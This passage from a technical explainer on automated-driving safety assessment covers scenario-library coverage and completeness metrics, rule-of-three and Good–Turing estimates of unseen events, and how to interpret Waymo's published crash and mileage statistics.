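The "no leading vehicle" category has a milder version of this problem. While the ego vehicle keeps its lane, it has either no lead vehicle or one that is cruising, speeding up or slowing down. These four categories account for almost all such driving, so the software could miss most cut-ins with little effect on the score.

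Search errors also affect the coverage score. If the software wrongly reports a braking lead vehicle during a stretch that matched nothing else, coverage rises. If it misses real scenarios, coverage falls, and the developer may look for new categories when the search rules are at fault. A coverage score should therefore be reported with the search's precision and recall.

Some cells in the tag count can never be full. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, mentions rain inside a tunnel. Other cells are just hard to fill, because a cut-in, for example, is much less likely on a single-lane road. Leaving impossible cells in the calculation keeps the score below 100% however much the developer records. Removing them is reasonable, but each removal needs a written reason, because a developer could also remove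 cells that are merely inconvenient.

It is also hard to score well on both questions at once. To account for more of the recordings, a developer has to add categories, including rare ones, and each rare category brings a set of nearly empty cells. If the highD team had added an eleventh category with hardly any scenarios, such as an ambulance approaching from behind, tag-based coverage at n = 20 would have fallen from 99.4% to about 90%, even though the library would have improved.

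### Coverage and completeness

Coverage is about breadth, or how many kinds of situation the library includes. Completeness is about depth, or whether the data and descriptions contain every detail that matters. De Gelder and colleagues ask about both at each stage:

| | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD | Do the scenarios include all its relevant aspects? | Do the recordings contain all its relevant details? |
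| The recordings | Do the scenarios include all their relevant aspects? | Do the scenario descriptions keep all their relevant details? |

Suppose a car cuts in ahead of a recording car that has no rear sensors, so the van behind is missing from the log. The cut-in still counts fully towards the tags "car", "changing lane left" and "slower". But the recording is incomplete, and in a test based on it the ADS can brake at full force without being hit from behind. If the log contains the van but the engineers stored only the path of the car that cut in, the scenario description is incomplete, and they can correct it without driving again.

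Which details a scenario description needs depends on the system being tested. The 2025 review uses the colour of the vehicle ahead as an example. An ADS that doesn't use cameras may respond the same way to a white car and a black one, so a description without the colour is complete for that system but incomplete for a camera-based ADS that responds differently to the two. Any claim that a shared library is complete therefore has to name the systems that will use it.

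Software can check some things, such as whether a scenario file follows the OpenSCENARIO format. But a valid file can describe two cars driving through each other or leave out important details, so someone still needs to watch the scenario in a viewer.

There is no accepted way to quantify completeness. According to the review, Glasmacher and colleagues (2024) were the first to set out an argument for completeness. They treat a list of scenario categories as either complete or incomplete, and consider it complete if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. They do not explain what "adequately" means.

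### Covering the values of parameters

Tags don't show how well a library covers the range of a quantity such as the gap in a cut-in. If every cut-in had a gap between 30 and 40 m, the library could contain examples of every cut-in tag but no difficult cases.

*Situation Coverage*, a 2015 report by Alexander, Hawkins and Rae at the University of York, proposes that a useful coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven doesn't meet these conditions because it has no upper limit, and neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find. The definition in *SCOUT* (2025), a tool for assessing scenario coverage, includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. This is a sensible aim, but coverage can't be calculated as a percentage this way because nobody can count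 all the possible behaviours.

Glasmacher and colleagues (2023) get a percentage by estimating the total. They draw an ellipsoid around each scenario's parameter values, so a recorded cut-in at 30 m/s and 20 m also covers similar speeds and gaps. They then measure the space that all the ellipsoids cover together. New recordings add less and less, because more of them fall within ellipsoids that already exist. Fitting a curve, the cumulative Weibull distribution, to this growth gives an estimate of the space that endless recording would cover:

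coverage after N scenarios = 1 − exp(−(N ÷ λ)ᵏ)

The data determine λ and k. With invented values of λ = 500 and k = 1, a library of 880 cut-ins would have 83% coverage, and a library twice that size would have 97%. Only infinite data would give 100%, so the method meets the first York condition but not the second. The estimated total depends on the drives already made, so the curve can level off even if nobody has recorded in snow.

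In *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles* (2023), Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues weight parameter values by how often they occur. They divide each parameter's range into sections and choose one test value to represent each. A test's contribution to coverage is the probability that a real value falls in its section, which is the area under that part of the parameter's distribution curve. For example, if half of all cut-ins have gaps of 5 to 20 m, 40% have gaps of 20 to 40 m, and 10% have longer ones, tests for the first two sections together contribute 90%.

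A developer could also let one test represent every gap and claim 100% coverage. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) therefore adds a limit on how much the real values within a section may vary. If gaps were spread evenly from 5 to 60 m, a single test would represent gaps with a standard deviation of about 16 m. Dividing the range into 11 sections of 5 m would reduce the standard deviation within each section to about 1.4 m.

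They tried the method on two scenarios at one junction, using recorded traffic to set the distributions of speed, heading, sideways position and starting time. They needed 83% fewer tests in one scenario and 76% fewer in the other to represent the values as well as evenly spread tests did. The saving depends on good recordings, because engineers would test rare values too coarsely if the data made them look rarer than they are.

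The 2025 review notes that the original method measures coverage of each parameter separately, so it doesn't measure coverage of combinations. A developer might test gaps from 5 to 60 m and speeds from 20 to 36 m/s, but never a 10 m gap at 36 m/s. In one of their two scenarios, Weissensteiner and Stettinger did treat together two closely related parameters, sideways position and heading.

Combinations of tags create the same difficulty. The 18 tags in the highD test form 153 pairs, so counting pairs in ten categories would give 1,530 cells instead of 180. Car developers often use a classification tree, which splits each condition into classes and then combines the classes into tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for a tree-like structure. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier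 work that found combinatorial testing has no systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

Other researchers measure how much of the driving software the tests use. One measure is the share of a neural network's neurons that become active during testing. Another is the share of the software's decision settings that, when changed, alter the result of at least one test. These measures can reveal parts of the software that no test has exercised, but they don't show whether the tests included conditions such as rain, because tests on dry roads alone can activate every neuron.

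### Setting a threshold

De Gelder and colleagues left the choice of coverage thresholds to future research, and the 2025 review still calls for metrics validated on real data. Until then, a developer can derive the target number of scenarios per cell from the failure rate it wants to detect. If an ADS fails one in ten scenarios in a cell, 29 independent tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails one in 100, about 300 tests are needed for the same chance.

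In the highD data, 15 of the 180 cells have fewer than 300 scenarios. Bringing the cell with 13 scenarios up to 300 would take 23 times as much driving, roughly a million kilometres. Engineers could instead sample variations of the 13 recorded events or stage more on a track, but should report these scenarios separately because they provide little evidence of how drivers behave in that situation.

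Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73% for parameter coverage, the share of a bell curve within three standard deviations of its average. Even at that level, the drivers mentioned earlier, who met 4.7 cut-ins an hour, would meet an uncovered one every 79 hours. The score would also be the same whether the developer left out the widest gaps or the tightest.

They also give a formula that requires more coverage when the tests are coarser:

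minimum coverage = 1 − 1 ÷ (250r + 10)

Here r measures the risk that remains because each test value stands for a range of real ones. Coverage must be at least 93.3% at r = 0.02 and at least 97.1% at r = 0.1. Weissensteiner and Stettinger present the formula as a simple illustration, and its constants do not come from crash data. The principle is still useful, because coverage that is high enough for fine testing may be too low for coarse testing.

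Standards offer little guidance on the coverage figure. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) is about how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. It sets requirements for relating scenarios to the ODD, but only gives recommendations for evaluating coverage from completed tests. A separate clause deals with comparing each planned test with what happened. The comparison affects coverage because if the ADS slows down early and a cut-in planned at 20 m happens at 26 m, the developer hasn't tested the 20 m gap.

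The 2025 review, part of the European project SUNRISE, describes coverage analysis as a step before the safety case, with the option of going back for more tests. It concludes that no single metric is enough and that a low coverage score may reflect conditions that cannot occur. It also warns that making a library more diverse can make it less representative if rare cases come to dominate.

Regulators are moving towards a similar position. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the European Commission's April 2026 proposal for explaining the UN's rules on automated driving. Under the proposal, manufacturers could evaluate coverage by operating environment, the vehicle's behavioural skills, scenario category and rules of the road, and by how these interact. According to a footnote, none of them is enough alone. For example, a library could have cut-ins on every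 type of motorway in the ODD but none in which the ego vehicle also has to make way for an ambulance.

A second Commission proposal from the same day, also on GlobalAutoRegs, covers tests of the fallback response, which is what the vehicle does when the ADS cannot continue normally. The proposal encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they ran. The revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing the sample size. This avoids imposing one sample size on very different vehicles, but a reviewer then has to judge whether 13 examples of a difficult merge are enough.

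## Estimating what the drives have not shown

A coverage score compares a library with a list somebody wrote, so it can't reveal a situation missing from both the list and the recordings. Engineers can still estimate how common such situations might be from the distance they have driven without a surprise and the number of event types they have recorded only once.

### No event in 100,000 km

Suppose a developer has recorded 100,000 km of motorway driving and has never seen a motorcycle ride between two lanes and then cut in ahead of the ego vehicle. If this happens at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving N kilometres without meeting one is:

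P(none) = (1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rN)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

By the rule of three, if a developer records 100,000 km without a particular event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000 km at 95% confidence. Even if the event occurs once per 100,000 km on average, the chance of driving that far without meeting one is 37%.

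The rule also assumes that the search would have found the event. If the software finds only half of such cut-ins, the upper limit doubles to 6 per 100,000 km.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning for fatal crashes. Their formula is n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), where n is the number of miles driven without a failure, C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This would take 100 vehicles, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

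Estimating the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires data that include about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimates that Waymo would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes. At the assumed 50,000 paid rides a week, of about 5 miles each, this would take over 20 years. Waymo now drives much more than that, and more than 90 million of its 271.3 million driverless miles came in the first half of 2026.

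Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few to compare reliably with any small number of deaths.

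The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's earlier update implies that the count was already three at the end of 2025. Some cases may be missing because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

The rule of three helps to interpret the results for individual cities. Waymo lists three areas with no such crashes, each as a 100% reduction:

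| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles (95%) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Atlanta record doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer there than an average human driver. Over the distance Waymo has driven in the city, an average human driver would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes, with a 15% chance of having none.

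Small counts can also make a company look worse than it is. The newsletter Changing Lanes discusses a report, by a Hunter College research programme and the group Open Plans, that puts Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One incident makes up a third of the case against Waymo. If the figure is based on three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

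Waymo's total also combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware. The company says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, but a developer who wants evidence about the current version alone has far fewer miles.

### The chance that the next scenario is of a new type

The rule of three gives a limit for an event that somebody has thought of. Engineers can estimate how often unnamed types occur by counting the types they have seen exactly once:

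chance that the next scenario is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ number of scenarios

Suppose a library has 1,000 cut-ins sorted by their combination of tags, and 12 combinations appear only once. The chance that the next cut-in has a new combination is about 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%. The 63 hours of driving described earlier had 4.7 cut-ins an hour. At that rate, the developer would meet a new combination about every 18 hours of driving.

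This works because 12 of the 1,000 cut-ins, the single cases, have a combination that none of the other 999 include. Each of those 12 would have been new to a library made up of the others. The next cut-in has 1,000 before it instead of 999, which makes almost no difference, so the chance that its combination is new is about 12 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

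Because 12 is a small count, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2%. The 1.2% is also a total for all the missing combinations, which could be 12 that each occur once in 1,000 cut-ins or 1,200 that each occur once in 100,000. It doesn't show whether any of them are dangerous.

The estimate depends heavily on the tags. It is zero if "cut-in" is the only category, because no type appears only once, and it approaches 100% if the tags are so fine that nearly every cut-in is unique. Tagging errors also affect it, because a car mistakenly tagged as a motorcycle can create a combination that doesn't exist. Someone should therefore watch the clips of all cut-ins whose type appears only once, which takes only a few minutes for 12.

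An estimate of how many scenario types the drives have not shown is meaningless if the list of types is fixed in advance. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of researchers who sorted American driving data into six types they had chosen beforehand, so they could not have discovered a seventh however much data they collected.

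### Collecting until nothing new turns up

Hauer and colleagues wanted a rule for when to stop collecting driving data. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a collector has to buy to complete an album. Each scenario type is a sticker in the album, and each recorded scenario is a sticker drawn from a packet.

One method adds a hypothetical missing scenario type, with a chosen probability, to the known types and scales down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1. Software then draws scenarios at random until every type has turned up, and repeats this many times to find the number of scenarios after which 95% of the runs have a complete set. If a developer has recorded more scenarios than that and found no new type, the developer concludes that no type at least as common as the hypothetical one is missing.

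They tried this on four sets of types, one based on the American data and the others invented:

| Known types | Missing type occurs once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 motorway types (invented) | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45 motorway types (invented) | 3,001 | 30,312 | Over 333,000 |
| 6 city types (real data) | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30 city types (invented) | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

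Most of the results are very close to the 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 given by the rule of three. The number of known types makes little difference unless some of them are as rare as the missing one, as in the last row. Hauer and colleagues don't explain why two figures in the last column are about 11% higher than the rule predicts.

In the set with 45 types, 50,000 recorded scenarios are enough to be 99% sure that no type occurring at least once in 10,000 is missing. The same confidence for a type that occurs once in 100,000 would require about 513,000 scenarios. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of the missing type is hard to choose in advance.

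The choice matters because many very rare types can add up to a large share of driving. Suppose 50 common types make up 90% of scenarios, and 10,000 rare types, each occurring once in 100,000 scenarios, make up the other 10%. On average, a developer would find:

| Scenarios recorded | Common types found | Rare types found | Chance that the next scenario is of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 9.9% |
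| 10,000 | 50 | 952 | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 6,321 | 3.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 10,000 | Almost 0% |

A graph of the common types would be flat after 1,000 scenarios, although one in ten new scenarios would still be of a type not yet seen. At 50,000 scenarios, the developer could correctly report having seen every type that makes up at least one in 10,000 scenarios, yet 6% of the next scenarios would be of a type not yet seen. The developer could estimate that 6% by dividing the number of types seen only once, about 3,000 by then, by the 50,000 scenarios.

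In 2020, Hartjen and colleagues looked for this kind of levelling off by counting the distinct sequences of manoeuvres that recorded road users performed. As de Gelder and colleagues note, the total number of possible sequences is unknown, so the count can't be used to work out what percentage of them the recordings include.

Other researchers ask when a fitted distribution of speeds or gaps stops changing. Wang and colleagues proposed a criterion for this in 2017, and de Gelder and colleagues followed in 2019 with an estimate of the error in the fitted curve. For one parameter and a Gaussian kernel, the error is approximately:

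error ≈ 1 ÷ (2√π × N × h) + (h⁴ ÷ 4) × ∫ f″(x)² dx

N is the number of events, h is the bandwidth, f is the true distribution and f″ measures how sharply its curve bends. More data reduce the first term and allow a smaller bandwidth, which reduces the second. With the best bandwidth, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data for one parameter and four times as much for four parameters. The error never reaches zero, so a developer has to decide how much error to accept.

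Nobody knows the true curve, so engineers estimate its shape from the recordings. If no driver in the data cut in 5 m ahead at 30 m/s, the calculation can't fill in that part of the curve. The estimate of the average gap can also become stable long before estimates of the extremes do. With 297 cut-ins, the statistical error in the average is about 6% of the standard deviation, but the most extreme 0.2% of cut-ins, which determined the strictest requirements earlier, would be expected to contain less than one event.

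### Clustered drives and new cities

All these estimates assume that each kilometre or scenario is an independent draw from a world that doesn't change. The 63 hours of driving show how far real recordings can be from this. Twenty drivers each drove the same 50 km route six times, 6,000 km in total. If they never met a certain event, the upper limit depends on what counts as a separate observation:

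| Separate observations | Number | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 6,000 | One event per 2,000 km |
| Drives | 120 | 2.5% of drives |
| Drivers | 20 | 14% of drivers |
| Routes | 1 | 95% of routes |

Calculating by kilometre suits events that can happen anywhere, such as sudden cut-ins. For events that depend on location, such as tram crossings, 6,000 km on one route give almost no information about other routes. The same road users may also appear in several events, for instance when a convoy of trucks produces several cut-ins in ten minutes.

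Failures cluster because every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software. In December 2023, two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo later recalled the software. Outsiders can't tell whether any earlier test had included a vehicle towed this way, because Waymo doesn't publish its full list of tests.

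Driving conditions also change when a service moves to a new area. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. Waymo said in its earlier update that its crash comparison didn't include snow because its cities had no appreciable snowfall. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a specialist on board in Denver, where snow is common. That comparison includes almost no driverless miles relevant to a Denver snowstorm, however many miles Waymo has driven in Phoenix.

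Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because the company has driven few miles on motorways, so its record offers little evidence about the motorway cut-in at 30 m/s. A developer should therefore calculate the upper limit separately for each kind of road and weather, using only the kilometres driven there.

### The heavy tail

Koopman has long argued that surprises on the road may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of extremely rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. If so, fixing the surprises found so far does little to reduce how often new ones appear.

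Suppose a vehicle meets a surprise once every 10,000 km on average. There might be ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 km, or 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion kilometres. In either case, the vehicle has met about 30 surprises after 300,000 km, and engineers have fixed every kind they have seen.

| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds fixed | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
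| Surprises that remain | 5% | 99.97% |
| Distance between new surprises | 200,000 km | 10,000 km |

The developer can tell which case is closer to its own by counting the kinds of surprise seen only once. With ten kinds, one or two of the 30 surprises would be the only example of their kind, while with 100,000 kinds, almost all of them would be. This is a good reason to record the kind of each surprise instead of just counting surprises.

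Engineers can look for rare events deliberately, for example by recording in places where motorcyclists often ride between lanes. This helps with events that planners can name or can predict from conditions such as large crowds, but not with events they wouldn't anticipate, such as a pickup being towed backwards. Because these drives aren't a random sample, engineers have to leave them out when they estimate how often new types of event appear.

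Crash records cover far more driving than any developer can record. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to Kalra and Paddock, so an event that happens once per billion miles happens about 3,000 times a year. But a situation that people handle easily and an ADS handles badly may never appear in those records.

Several such situations have occurred. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the transport writer David Zipper, who points to self-driving cars that drove into floodwater or through an active crime scene where police had their guns drawn. Zipper argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that the evidence doesn't yet settle the overall question.

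The Argument replies that such mistakes should be weighed against the crashes that automated vehicles avoid, and puts the reduction in harm at roughly 80% to 90% by a range of measures. This is a strong reply to the claim that a heavy tail must make a vehicle more dangerous than a human driver, since a vehicle can respond safely to an unfamiliar situation, for instance by slowing down. But the average reduction comes from places where the vehicles already drive, so it is weaker evidence that they will be safe in a new city.

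Generated scenarios can fill some gaps. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) describes a way to create critical motorway scenarios by sampling from recorded ones, aiming to reach "unknown unsafe" situations. But if the recordings contain only cars and trucks that drive normally, the samples won't include a vehicle moving backwards behind a tow truck.

Developers therefore also have to prepare for surprises after release. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) accepts that automated vehicles will always meet new rare cases, and recommends varied training data to reduce failures. Waymo's vehicles can ask a remote worker for more information in uncommon situations. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, which it apparently didn't when it misjudged the towed pickup. Stopping to wait for an answer can also cause harm. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while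 avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) describes one such case, in which a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin.

Monitoring can find rare events quickly in a large fleet. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would encounter a once-in-10-million-miles event about every three weeks. But passengers and other road users bear the risk until engineers fix the problem, and crash reports can miss incidents such as a blocked ambulance.

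Outsiders need the mileage as well as the incidents to calculate any of these limits. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' road safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The comparison was possible because Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, as Walford (2026) explains in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*. Other companies don't publish their miles, so a report of no crashes from one of them could cover 10,000 miles or 10 million.
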